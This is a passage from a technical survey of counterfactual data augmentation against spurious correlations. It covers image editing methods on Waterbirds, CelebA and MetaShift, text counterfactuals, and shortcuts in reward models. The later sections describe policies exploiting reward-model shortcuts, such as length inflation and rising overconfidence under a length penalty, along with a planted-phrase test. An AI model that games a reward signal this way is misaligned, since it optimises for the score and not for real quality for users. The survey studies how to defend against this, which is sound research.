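AutoBackSwap, by Roder and Schweighofer, replaces the attention maps with a trained detector. For Waterbirds, one person spent just over four hours marking which cells of a 16-by-16 grid contained the bird in 287 images. A small network trained on these marks then located the birds in the rest of the training set. The method cuts out each bird, fills the hole in the background with a pretrained infilling network, and pastes birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds throughout training. It also slightly rotates, resizes and shifts the birds.

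The detector produces two masks for each image. A tight mask cuts out the bird with as little background as possible, because any water left around a waterbird would preserve the shortcut. A looser mask is used to remove the whole bird from its original background, because a leftover wing could lead the infilling network to draw another bird.

AutoBackSwap chooses backgrounds without attribute labels. It picks one of the two classes at random and takes a background from a picture of that class. Since 95% of each class has its usual background, each bird gets a water background about half the time. The resulting group shares match those from LISA's same-class rule on the natural data, so AutoBackSwap also changes the group proportions.

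Roder and Schweighofer ruled out changed proportions as the whole explanation by removing all 240 bias-conflicting pictures from the training set, which left none for reweighting to emphasise. They also used Spawrious, which has generated pictures of four dog breeds on six backgrounds, and their own Spurious Vehicles, which has four kinds of vehicle in four settings. In the "many-to-many" versions, pairs of classes have fixed backgrounds in training and swap them at test time. The comparison includes a 2021 method by Chang, Adam and Goldenberg that uses exact object masks for all training pictures.

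| Training data | ERM | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining | Chang and colleagues | AutoBackSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, all groups | 74.9% | 82.2% | 90.7% | 85.7% | 93.0% |
| Waterbirds, rare groups removed | 33.4% | 27.6% | 15.1% | 79.1% | 92.2% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one easy | 89.1% | 91.9% | 89.6% | 93.3% | 88.9% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one medium | 34.5% | 54.9% | 45.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |
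| Spawrious, many-to-many hard | 51.3% | 47.1% | 39.1% | 66.7% | 64.3% |
| Spurious Vehicles | 9.5% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 87.5% | 87.2% |

These are worst-group accuracies. Without the rare groups, AutoBackSwap loses less than a point on Waterbirds, while Group DRO and last-layer retraining fall below ERM. Resampling the remaining pictures can't produce a waterbird on land, so AutoBackSwap's gain has to come from new examples. Generic augmentation doesn't supply these examples either, and adding mixup, CutMix and random colour changes to ERM lowered its accuracy in the same setting from 33.4% to 15.9%.

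Waterbirds is an easy case for AutoBackSwap because Sagawa and colleagues made the dataset by pasting birds onto backgrounds. AutoBackSwap repeats that process, so its training pictures look much like the test pictures. Spurious Vehicles is better evidence because an image generator produced each vehicle and its surroundings together. The gain there was almost 78 points. But the prompts kept the framing and viewpoint consistent, which probably makes the vehicles easier to swap than they would be in ordinary photographs.

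Masking out the background doesn't seem to be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on birds against plain grey, and it did little better than ERM on ordinary Waterbirds pictures. A network probably needs training pictures of the same kinds of bird on varied backgrounds to learn to ignore the background.

The quality of the filled backgrounds matters less. Without the rare groups, replacing the infilling network with scrambled pixels or the background's average colour lowered performance by only about 2 points. A fixed grey or random noise did somewhat worse. Drawing backgrounds from the whole training set, regardless of class, reached 91.7%.

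### Translating images and swapping features

Learned edits predate the current image generators. In *Model Patching*, Goel, Gu and colleagues (2020) train a CycleGAN for each class, which is a pair of networks that learn to translate between two sets of images without matched examples. For waterbirds, one network turns pictures on water into pictures on land, and the other does the reverse. The method needs the attribute of every training example. It doesn't use a pretrained generator, so it has to learn what waterbirds on land look like from 56 pictures.

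Each training picture then has an imagined version in every group of its class. The classifier trains on the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{groups}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}_s+\mathcal{L}_t\big)$$

where the first term takes the loss of the worst group within each class and averages over the classes. The term *L<sub>s</sub>* penalises different predictions for the translated versions of one picture, and *L<sub>t</sub>* penalises a gap between their average prediction and the prediction for the original. (Here λ sets the strength of the penalty and has nothing to do with mixing.) If the network gives "landbird" a probability of 90% on the land version and 50% on the water version, *L<sub>s</sub>* is about 0.10. It is zero if both are 70%.

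The accompanying theorem shows why the translations have to be good. For two groups per class, it states that

$$I\big(\hat Y;Z\mid[X]\big)\le\mathbb{E}\Big(\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_s}+\sum_z\sqrt{\mathcal{L}^{z}_{\text{CG}}}\Big)^2$$

The left side measures how much the prediction Ŷ still reveals about the background *Z* once the bird is fixed. The terms with *L*<sub>CG</sub> measure how easily an ideal discriminator can tell translated pictures from real ones. If it can tell them apart easily, the bound is loose, even for a classifier that treats all the translations alike.

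| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Model Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, odd or even, with a zigzag as shortcut | 71.5% | 93.3% | 97.8% |
| Waterbirds | 72.7% | 83.8% | 89.1% |
| CelebA with most non-blond women removed | 62.2% | 82.2% | 83.9% |
| Skin lesions, with bandages only on benign ones | 65.6% | 65.0% | 77.5% |

The ablations suggest that the translated images contributed only a small part of the gain in worst-group accuracy. When Goel and colleagues added CycleGAN images to ERM training, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 76.9%, compared with 89.1% for the full method, Model Patching. When they kept the full objective but replaced the translations with generic changes such as rotations, flips and colour shifts, accuracy reached 88.5% at the best penalty strength. Using both the translations and the generic changes gave 90.6%. However, the translations halved the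 largest accuracy gap between groups of the same class, from 6.5 points to 3.1.

The skin lesion result would matter most in practice, because the classifier detected 78.9% of malignant lesions, compared with 65.6% under ERM. But the area under the ROC curve was 92.5% for both methods, so the new classifier ranked lesions no better overall. At least part of the improvement may therefore come from classifying more lesions as malignant.

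Kim, Lee and Choo (2021), in *BiaSwap*, translate images without attribute labels. They first train a deliberately biased classifier with the loss from Learning from Failure, and give each image the score

$$\text{score}(x)=\big|\,\mathbf{1}[\text{prediction correct}]-\text{confidence}\,\big|$$

An image scores 0.05 if the biased classifier labels it correctly with 95% confidence, and 0.90 if the classifier labels it wrongly with 90% confidence. Images that score above average count as bias-conflicting. A swapping autoencoder encodes each image's content and style separately, then redraws bias-aligned images in the style of bias-conflicting ones. It learns which style to transfer by comparing small patches, drawn mostly from regions that the biased classifier relies on. The final classifier trains on both the original and redrawn images.

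Kim and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on Colored MNIST, Corrupted CIFAR-10 and two sets of natural photographs. Style transfer can change a colour or texture that covers the object, which cutting out the object cannot do. But the method assumes that the biased classifier relies on the shortcut. If the classifier relied on the bird instead, as the ERM network in *Decompose-and-Compose* did, the transfer could change the bird's plumage but keep its label.

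The method of Lee and colleagues, often called DFA, recombines features from different pictures instead of making new images. Two encoders turn each picture into a list of core features and a list of shortcut features. They learn this split without attribute labels, using the weights from Learning from Failure. After a set number of training steps, the method shuffles the shortcut features among the pictures in a batch, so that one picture's core features are joined to another's shortcut features. Shuffling too early does harm because each list still contains both kinds of features.

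With 0.5% bias-conflicting examples, DFA reached 65.2% accuracy on the unbiased test set of Colored MNIST, compared with 52.5% for Learning from Failure and 35.2% for ERM. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, DFA scored 30.0%, Learning from Failure 28.6% and ERM 23.1%, so swapping added little to the reweighting there. ReBias, which assumes in advance that the shortcut is a colour or texture, did better than DFA on Colored MNIST, with 70.5%, but no better than ERM on Corrupted CIFAR-10.

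### Editing with diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, can redraw a masked region to fit a written description. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, use one to replace the object and leave the background alone. Their method, Diffusion Driven Balancing, works as follows:

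1. Learn a new "word" for each class from 20 to 40 pictures, by adjusting the word until the generator can use it to reproduce them. This is called textual inversion.
2. Select the training pictures with the lowest ERM loss, which are mostly bias-aligned.
3. Find the object with LangSAM, a pretrained model that segments whatever a text prompt names, such as "bird".
4. Have Stable Diffusion redraw the masked region as an object of the other class, and change the label accordingly.
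5. Discard edits that seem to have failed, and retrain the ERM network on the original and edited pictures.

Step 5 uses the ERM network to filter the edited pictures. It discards a picture if the network still gives the old class at least the average probability it gave that class in training, or if the redrawn region contributes too little to the score for the new class. On Waterbirds, this removed 924 of 2,412 edits. The remaining edits raised the number of waterbirds on land from 56 to about 800.

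The network that judges the edited images has the same bias that the edits are meant to correct. If it recognises landbirds by the forest, it may classify even a perfectly drawn waterbird in a forest as a landbird, and the method will then discard the image. The lenient threshold probably limits how many good images are lost this way. Pruning still raised worst-group accuracy from 91.3% to 93.0% on Waterbirds and from 81.7% to 85.8% on CelebA.

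Diffusion Driven Balancing doesn't need attribute labels for the whole training set, but it uses them on validation data for tuning. The pictures in step 1 come from the rare groups and are either validation pictures with attribute labels or training pictures with a high loss. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.9% without the learned words, and 90.5%, 89.9%, 93% and 90.3% with words learned from 10, 20, 30 and 40 pictures, respectively. The reported 93.0% is about 3 points above the results with 20 and 40 pictures. Its standard deviation of 0.1 points covers only repeated retraining, not repeated image generation.

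A later paper supports this caution. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) lists Diffusion Driven Balancing at 88.4% on Waterbirds, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

Their own method redraws the background. It finds the object with two pretrained models, Grounding DINO and Segment Anything, and uses a third, FLUX.1-Fill, to draw four new backgrounds from fixed prompts. For Waterbirds, the prompts describe an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape and a forest. The method then pastes the original object back with softened edges and keeps the picture if the detector can still find the object.

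Training has two stages. The first is self-supervised and uses no class labels. The network learns to give two versions of the same bird similar features and to keep the features of different pictures apart. The second stage trains the network with group-balanced ERM for two passes and then with Group DRO for four more, at lower learning rates in the earlier layers. Group DRO needs attribute labels on the original training pictures, and the labels for the generated pictures come from their prompts.

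The full method reached 92.5% on Waterbirds, against 70.8% for ERM and 91.6% for Group DRO. Without the self-supervised stage it reached 89.6%, so training Group DRO on the generated pictures did no better than the listed Group DRO result without them. Yadav and colleagues conclude that generated pictures are most useful for teaching the network to treat two versions of an object alike, as Model Patching also found. But using the same learning rate in all layers lowered the score further, to 85.8%, so details of fine-tuning can matter more than the self-supervised stage. The Group DRO baseline may also have been trained differently.

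### Edits compared with better balance

The next table compares the worst-group accuracy of each editing method with that of ERM and the best result from reweighting, resampling or last-layer retraining in the same paper. Each cell lists ERM first, then the best of those other results, then the editing method.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Patching | 72.7 / 83.8 / 89.1% | 62.2 / 82.2 / 83.9% (altered) | – |
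| Decompose-and-Compose | 70.8 / 92.3 / 92.3% | 41.7 / 88.9 / 81.9% | 61.3 / 72.8 / 78.3% |
| Diffusion Driven Balancing | 74.6 / 92.9 / 93.0% | 42.2 / 88.3 / 85.8% | 67.0 / 72.8 / 81.2% |
| AutoBackSwap | 74.9 / 90.7 / 93.0% | – | – |
| Yadav and colleagues | 70.8 / 92.3 / 92.5% | – | 61.3 / 72.8 / 81.7% |

When every group has some training examples, editing images adds little to good balancing. Model Patching reports the largest margin on Waterbirds, but its Group DRO baseline is 7.6 points below the 91.4% that Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues list for the same method. On the full CelebA dataset, both editing methods do worse than the best balancing method.

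MetaShift differs because all its test animals are on shelves, as in LISA's experiments, and the training pictures lack that setting. Reweighting the training pictures cannot produce a new setting, and editing methods lead by 5.5 to 8.9 points. Last-layer retraining does use validation pictures with shelves, but there are only 81. The ranking among the editing methods is uncertain because the test set has only 201 cats and 259 dogs. With 201 pictures, the standard error of an accuracy near 80% is almost 3 points.

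Two of these methods also reweight heavily. On Waterbirds, Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues add the average loss on combined pictures to the ordinary loss with a weight of 10, so combined pictures account for over 90% of the objective. Yazdan Parast and colleagues give edited pictures of the two classes weights of 6 and 10, so in a batch with edited pictures of both classes, these pictures make up about 94% of the objective. Nearly all the combined and edited pictures are bias-conflicting. Neither paper reports a control that gives the original bias-conflicting pictures the same total weight, so their Waterbirds scores don't separate the effect of the new pictures from the effect of the weights.

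### How edits fail

When a mask is inexact, cutting away part of the object does more harm than keeping some background. Roder and Schweighofer tested both errors using the exact masks available for Waterbirds. Marking every grid cell that touched the bird lowered worst-group accuracy slightly, while marking only cells completely inside it lowered accuracy sharply. Coarser grids of 4 or 8 cells per side also did much worse. On Spurious Vehicles, exact masks raised the score from 87.2% to 90.1%.

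Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues have no separate detector, so they treat low loss as a sign that the attention map is right. They warn that using more high-loss images produces combined images with wrong labels. When they used every correctly classified image, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 81.9% to 76.1%.

An edit can fail even when the segmentation model works, because the object may be tiny or missing. In MetaShift, some pictures labelled "dog" contain a tiny dog or none at all, and Diffusion Driven Balancing discarded 299 of 400 attempts to turn dogs into cats. In CelebA, it struggled with people who were bald or wore hats. Its LangSAM masks also sometimes covered the face along with the hair, so the generator redrew both.

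Yazdan Parast and colleagues address this last problem by learning the new word from rare-group pictures. If the mask covers a man's whole head and the word was learned from pictures of non-blond women, the generator draws a non-blond woman. This changes more than intended, but the result still belongs to the group they wanted to enlarge.

Automatic checks catch only some errors. Yadav and colleagues check whether a detector can still find the object, but this wouldn't reveal a second bird that the generator added to the background.

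Editing can leave traces that give a network a new shortcut. After Diffusion Driven Balancing, nearly all the edited pictures on land show waterbirds and nearly all those on water show landbirds. A network could fit most of the training set by predicting the bird that matches the background in pictures that look real and the other bird in pictures that look edited. It would then fail on real pictures of waterbirds in forests. The method's high Waterbirds score suggests that this didn't happen much, but subtler traces might be harder to notice on a less familiar dataset.

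Editing every picture in the same way prevents the classifier from using editing artefacts to predict the class. In AutoBackSwap all the training pictures are composites, so a visible seam does not indicate the class. Model Patching translates in both directions and adds the term *L<sub>t</sub>* to make the classifier ignore artefacts. Yazdan Parast and colleagues describe another approach, *From Fake to Real*, which trains first on a balanced synthetic dataset and then on the real one. They object that it is sensitive to prompts and requires knowing the bias in advance.

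An image generator may add biases of its own, such as drawing every lake at sunrise or every blond man with the same haircut. How much this matters depends on whether it redraws the background or the object. If it draws the same set of backgrounds for both classes, as in the method of Yadav and colleagues, the sunrises are equally common behind waterbirds and landbirds. If it draws the objects, its biases become part of what the class looks like. In Diffusion Driven Balancing, all the edited waterbirds depend on a word learned from a few dozen pictures, so peculiarities of those pictures could spread to hundreds of training examples. The checks in both papers are applied to one picture at a time, so they can't detect such a pattern across the whole set.

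Roder and Schweighofer state that AutoBackSwap doesn't address shortcuts within the object, such as its texture, or traces of how people collected the data. Redrawing the object can address some of these. For CelebA, Yazdan Parast and colleagues generated images with short, straight blond hair to weaken the link between hair colour and hair shape. They beat *Decompose-and-Compose* by about 4 points. The other options are transferring style or swapping features, but these depend on a biased network separating the shortcut correctly.

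Cut-and-paste edits can also create implausible scenes, such as a bird at the wrong angle or scale. Roder and Schweighofer saw no harm to average accuracy, but they advise checking the composites before using the method where errors are dangerous. They also suggest that a generator could blend object and background more plausibly.

Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Segment Anything were trained on far more pictures than any of these benchmarks contain. When a method that uses them beats Group DRO, the better result may come from the outside model's earlier training on birds and dogs. Yazdan Parast and colleagues treat their dependence on such models as a minor limitation that will shrink as the models improve. That is reasonable if the goal is only a better classifier, but the comparison with Group DRO is still uneven.

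The comparison between AutoBackSwap and its closest competitor is closer to even on Waterbirds, where AutoBackSwap's detector learned from 287 hand-marked pictures and the competitor had exact masks for every training picture. On Spawrious and Spurious Vehicles, Roder and Schweighofer used SAM 3 to imitate a human annotator and mark the pictures. Outside models can also make background swapping unnecessary. CLIP, with no training on Spawrious, reached 90.3% accuracy on the worst group of the one-to-one medium version, almost 18 points above AutoBackSwap, though it did far worse than ERM on Waterbirds.

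## Changing attributes in text and preference data

Changing one attribute of a text means rewriting the passage, because text has no background to cut out. If most romantic films in the training data have good reviews, the positive review "This romantic film is a delight" is bias-aligned. Changing the label but keeping the genre could give "This romantic film is a bore", and changing the genre but keeping the label could give "This horror film is a delight". Both edited reviews are bias-conflicting.

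An editor has to know that genre is the shortcut to choose to change it, but can change the label knowing only what makes a review positive. After a label edit, whatever the editor left unchanged appears with both labels, including shortcuts that nobody has noticed.

### Human edits of reviews and sentence pairs

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed the "worst ever" scene in a sports film to the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Each edit took about five minutes and cost $0.65, and the final dataset has 2,440 reviews with one edited version each.

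The table gives accuracy on original test reviews and then on edited ones:

| Training reviews | Linear classifier | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% / 51.0% | 87.4% / 82.2% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% / 54.3% | 90.2% / 86.1% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 edited | 83.7% / 87.3% | 88.5% / 95.1% |

The linear classifier trained on original reviews gave large weights to words such as "romantic" and "horror". The workers left these words unchanged when they edited the reviews, so the words no longer predicted the label once the training data included both versions.

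Results on the edited test reviews may overstate the method's benefit, because a model could learn how the workers write. BERT could tell edited reviews from original ones with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Reviews and posts from other sources are a better test. With the training set held at 3,400 reviews, including edited reviews raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

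Kaushik and colleagues did the same for SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MultiNLI. Workers rewrote either the first or the second sentence to produce each of the other two labels. In the original data, the label can often be predicted from the second sentence alone. A network that saw only second sentences reached 60.2% accuracy after training on 8,300 original pairs, but 44.0% after training on a mix of original and edited pairs of the same total size. Always choosing the most common label gives 34.7%. Rewriting the first sentence weakens this shortcut because the same second sentence then appears with all three labels. For BERT with both sentences, training with the edited pairs raised accuracy on edited pairs from 55.4% to 67.1% and lowered it on original pairs from 77.8% to 73.5%.

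### When the edits are too much alike

However, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that adding edited pairs had no advantage over adding a similar number of ordinary pairs, and could make models less robust to difficult examples.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. Suppose each input has two core features and a shortcut feature, and take the example (1, 1, 1) with label 1. If every edit flips only the first core feature, the edited copy is (−1, 1, 1) with label 0. The second core feature is then as uninformative about the label as the shortcut, so a linear model gives neither any weight. Joshi and He prove that such a model can do worse than one trained on the unedited data if the edited features carry too little of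 the core signal.

One text example is a picture caption about a lady whose two children are eating pizza. The sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from the caption. Changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three" makes the sentence contradict the caption. Training a model only on verb edits does little to teach it about numbers.

To test this, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits by type. They trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with training on 1,400 unedited pairs. The columns show the type of edit in the test data:

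| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Number changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Word replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on word replacements or insertions helped on test edits of the same type and hurt on the other types shown. Training on phrase replacements, the broadest category, transferred best. The pattern was weaker on a dataset of yes/no questions, where training on word replacements beat the baseline on all five types of edit tested.

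When Joshi and He added edit types one at a time while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MultiNLI rose. Simply collecting more edits did not have the same effect, and above about 2,000 examples the unedited pairs gave better results. The starting model also matters. On MultiNLI, edits made almost no difference to BERT (60.2% against 59.7%) and lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 73.8% to 70.0%, perhaps because RoBERTa had already learned from its larger pretraining what it could have learned from the edits.

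The edits even strengthened one shortcut. Among SNLI pairs with a negation word, contradictions made up a larger share of the edited pairs than of the unedited ones. On MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation but aren't contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. Label-changing edits can therefore weaken shortcuts that nobody listed, but only if the editors don't repeatedly make changes that create or strengthen other shortcuts.

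### Length and format in reward models

Developers of chatbots can't write down a rule for a good answer, so they ask people which of two answers is better. A reward model learns from these comparisons to give an answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). In the usual form, the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in scores sets the probability that people prefer the first answer:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

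The developers then train a language model, called the policy, to produce answers with high scores.

In preference data, a shortcut is any feature that chosen answers tend to have but that doesn't make them better. Length is the best-known example. In the data used in *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one in about 60% of pairs, so picking the longer answer beats guessing. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to the score for every 100 words. Padding an answer with 400 empty words then raises its score by 2, and the model gives the padded version an 88% chance of being better than the original.

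*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that leading reward models, GPT-4 and human raters all favour lists, links, bold text and emojis. It also found that a reward model developed a significant format bias when less than 1% of its training data was biased. *SteerRM* (2026) notes that many reward models score close to chance on the hard setting of RM-Bench, a test that controls for style.

A shortcut does more harm in a reward model than in a classifier, because misleading inputs reach a classifier by chance, while training pushes the policy towards answers that exploit the reward model's shortcut. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the average answer length of the language model Qwen3-8B on one benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (word pieces). The paper's method, which rescales the reward to discourage needless length, raised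 the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers averaging 1,178 tokens, so the policy didn't need the extra length to improve.

The direction of the bias can also change with the task. On mathematical problems, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that ordinary reward models gave longer answers much lower scores. A fixed length penalty would worsen this bias.

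### Borrowing answers from other prompts

Liu and colleagues make new preference pairs without writing any new text. Their method, RRM (robust reward model), works as follows:

1. Take a prompt with its chosen and rejected answers, and add the chosen and rejected answers of two other prompts picked at random.
2. Form all 15 pairs of these six answers, always with the first prompt. One of them is the original pair, which keeps its label.
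3. In eight pairs, only one answer belongs to the prompt. Label it the winner, even if people had originally rejected it.
4. In the other six pairs, neither answer belongs to the prompt. Label them as ties.
5. Run an ordinary reward model on a random half of the new pairs, and keep those where its predicted probability is off by at least 0.2.
6. Train a new reward model on the original pairs and the ones kept.

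If the prompt asks how to boil an egg, a long, bulleted answer about tax returns loses to a single line about eggs and ties with a single line about tax returns. Length and formatting don't help in either case. The procedure turned 700,000 pairs into 2.4 million.

Liu and colleagues argue that these pairs remove any causal effect of such features on the predicted preference. This claim seems too strong. None of the new pairs contains two answers to the prompt, so a flexible model could satisfy every rule by checking relevance first and counting words only when both answers are relevant.

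In practice, the method raised the accuracy of a reward model built on Gemma-2-9B from 80.6% to 84.2% on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat questions and from 78.5% to 83.9% on safety, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning.

The effect on the policy was larger. Best-of-64 means sampling 64 answers and keeping the one with the highest score. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the policy itself on preference pairs, here the best and worst of five of its own answers according to the reward model. The win rate is against GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, statistically corrected for length.

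| Reward model | Use | Win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Best-of-64 | 40.5% | 2,992 |
| RRM | Best-of-64 | 62.8% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | DPO | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | DPO | 48.3% | 1,559 |
| RRM without ties | DPO | 51.7% | 1,722 |
| RRM | DPO | 52.5% | 1,723 |

ODIN, an earlier method, separates length from quality in the score and addresses no other shortcut. It achieved more than three quarters of RRM's gain under DPO, and it scored slightly higher than RRM on MT-Bench, a test of conversation (8.39 against 8.31, with 7.27 for the ordinary reward model). Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from fixing length, and the ties contributed very little.

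RRM also balances the data, since its chosen and rejected answers are much closer in length than the original ones. The comparison doesn't include a reward model trained on original pairs resampled to balance length, so the question that Teney and colleagues raised about selective mixup applies here too. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found RRM's approach effective.

### Rewriting answers to make them better or worse

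RRM's new pairs contrast relevant answers with irrelevant ones, which says little about what separates a good relevant answer from a poor one. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use a language model to supply that contrast. Their method, Crome, has five steps:

1. Ask a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) for five attributes that determine the quality of an answer, such as factual accuracy.
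2. Have it rewrite answers along one attribute at a time, improving weak answers and spoiling strong ones while changing as little else as possible. The better version wins.
3. Pair two answers, original or rewritten, with an unrelated question, and label them as a tie.
4. Keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.
5. Train on the original and new pairs together.

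For the question about eggs, "Boil it for ten minutes for a hard yolk" might become "Boil it for two minutes for a hard yolk". Both versions have the same length and format, so the reward model can distinguish them only by their factual content.

Many rewrites are less clean than this. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, and the new pairs would then teach the length shortcut again. Step 3 counters this by presenting the same two answers where neither clarity nor length matters. With Δ for the difference between the two scores, the loss is

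$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{\text{preferences}}\log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where λ sets the weight of the ties and is 1 in the experiments. A tie costs least when Δ is zero, at 0.69, and costs 1.13 when Δ is 2.

Srivastava and colleagues trained on about 60,000 original pairs. They tested on RewardBench and on reWordBench, which alters RewardBench's texts without changing their meaning, for instance by paraphrasing them, adding typing errors or inserting comments into code. The reward models in this table compare two answers directly and use Gemma-2-9B:

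| Method | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 72.7% |
| Crome, rewrites by Gemma-3-27B | 85.2% | 67.9% |

Nearly all of Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench came from safety (87.1% against 74.7%) and reasoning (94.4% against 87.3%). On difficult chat questions it did worse than RRM in three of the six combinations of base model and type of reward model.

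The last row suggests that part of the gain comes from knowledge passed on by the rewriting model. With the weaker Gemma-3-27B as the rewriter, the lead over RRM shrank by half or more on both benchmarks. Srivastava and colleagues reasonably take the remaining lead as a sign that the method itself works, but a user with a poor rewriter should expect a smaller gain. The method also takes a lot of compute, since it starts from about ten rewrites for each original example.

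The experiments used Crome only to select answers, not to train a policy. With 32 answers to choose from, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice to RRM's in 45% of cases and RRM's in 22%, with the rest tied. On harmful requests, choosing from more answers made the selected answers less safe under every reward model, though least so under Crome. With two answers to choose from, about 32% of the selected answers complied under all three models. With 32 answers, the share rose to 39.4% for Crome, 41.7% for RRM and 42.1% for the ordinary reward model.

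### Naming the shortcut first

RRM requires no list of attributes, and Crome requires a list of qualities but not of shortcuts. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, instead named five shortcuts in advance: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They selected preference pairs in which neither answer had a given shortcut, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the chosen answer as the winner.

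To measure the effect, they checked how often reward models disagreed with the majority of three human judges on pairs that differ mainly in one feature. Average disagreement across the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

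Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection. The original reward models favoured lists about as often as people did, so there was little to correct. Overcorrection is likely because every new pair puts the feature in the rejected answer, which makes the feature's absence a new shortcut. Adding the feature to some of the chosen answers too would avoid this.

Several methods try to find the shortcuts automatically. *UNMASK* (2026) searches preference data for surface features that predict which answer people chose. Without hints, it found length and formatting in one part of the benchmark RewardBench 2 and apologetic refusals in another. It found nothing in a third part, which could mean either that there was no shortcut or that its features couldn't express it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations of a reward model's preferences, picks out those unrelated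 to quality, and rewrites rejected answers to include the features they describe, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues do.

*DynaCF* (2026) makes counterfactual answers with simple rules that substitute words and normalise the text, and it checks that numbers in mathematics and code are preserved. This limits errors compared with free rewriting, which can change more than intended, but the method can only address shortcuts that such rules can change.

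*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) edits the prompt instead of the answer, and applies the idea while training the policy. It uses about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ in demographic information. Each pair is labeled for whether the answer should depend on that information, since a patient's age, for example, can properly change medical advice. The method evens out the expected rewards across the pairs where the answer shouldn't depend on it.

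New pairs may not always be necessary. *HARVE* (2026) compares good answers with ones that exploit a reward model, finds the directions in the model's features that separate them, and removes those directions from the final scoring layer. It reports better robustness than fine-tuning across eight reward models. Like last-layer retraining on images, this suggests that much of the problem comes from how the last layer weights the features.

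### What happens to unlisted shortcuts

Some experiments test whether a shortcut weakens when nobody has identified it in advance. Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers in the training data. They then added it at random to a policy's answers and used each reward model to select the best. The answers selected with RRM contained the phrase less often than those selected with the ordinary reward model, although RRM was built without reference to the phrase.

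Crome's results on reWordBench support the same conclusion. Crome was more accurate than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration, and its training included none of them. However, Crome also ranks unaltered answers better than RRM does. Crome's score was 19.8% lower on the altered texts than on RewardBench, and RRM's was 21.5% lower, so most of Crome's advantage on reWordBench comes from better ranking in general rather than less sensitivity to the alterations.

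Removing one shortcut can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, against a reward model with a length penalty. With the strongest penalty, average answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the language model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, neither had changed during training. A likely reason is that shorter answers leave out hedging, which reward models tend to score badly anyway.

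This was a penalty rather than augmentation, so RRM and Crome may not have the same effect. The risk seems greater for methods that train against a single named feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected several features at once and found that length, jargon and vagueness all improved, but they measured this on fixed pairs of answers and didn't train a policy.

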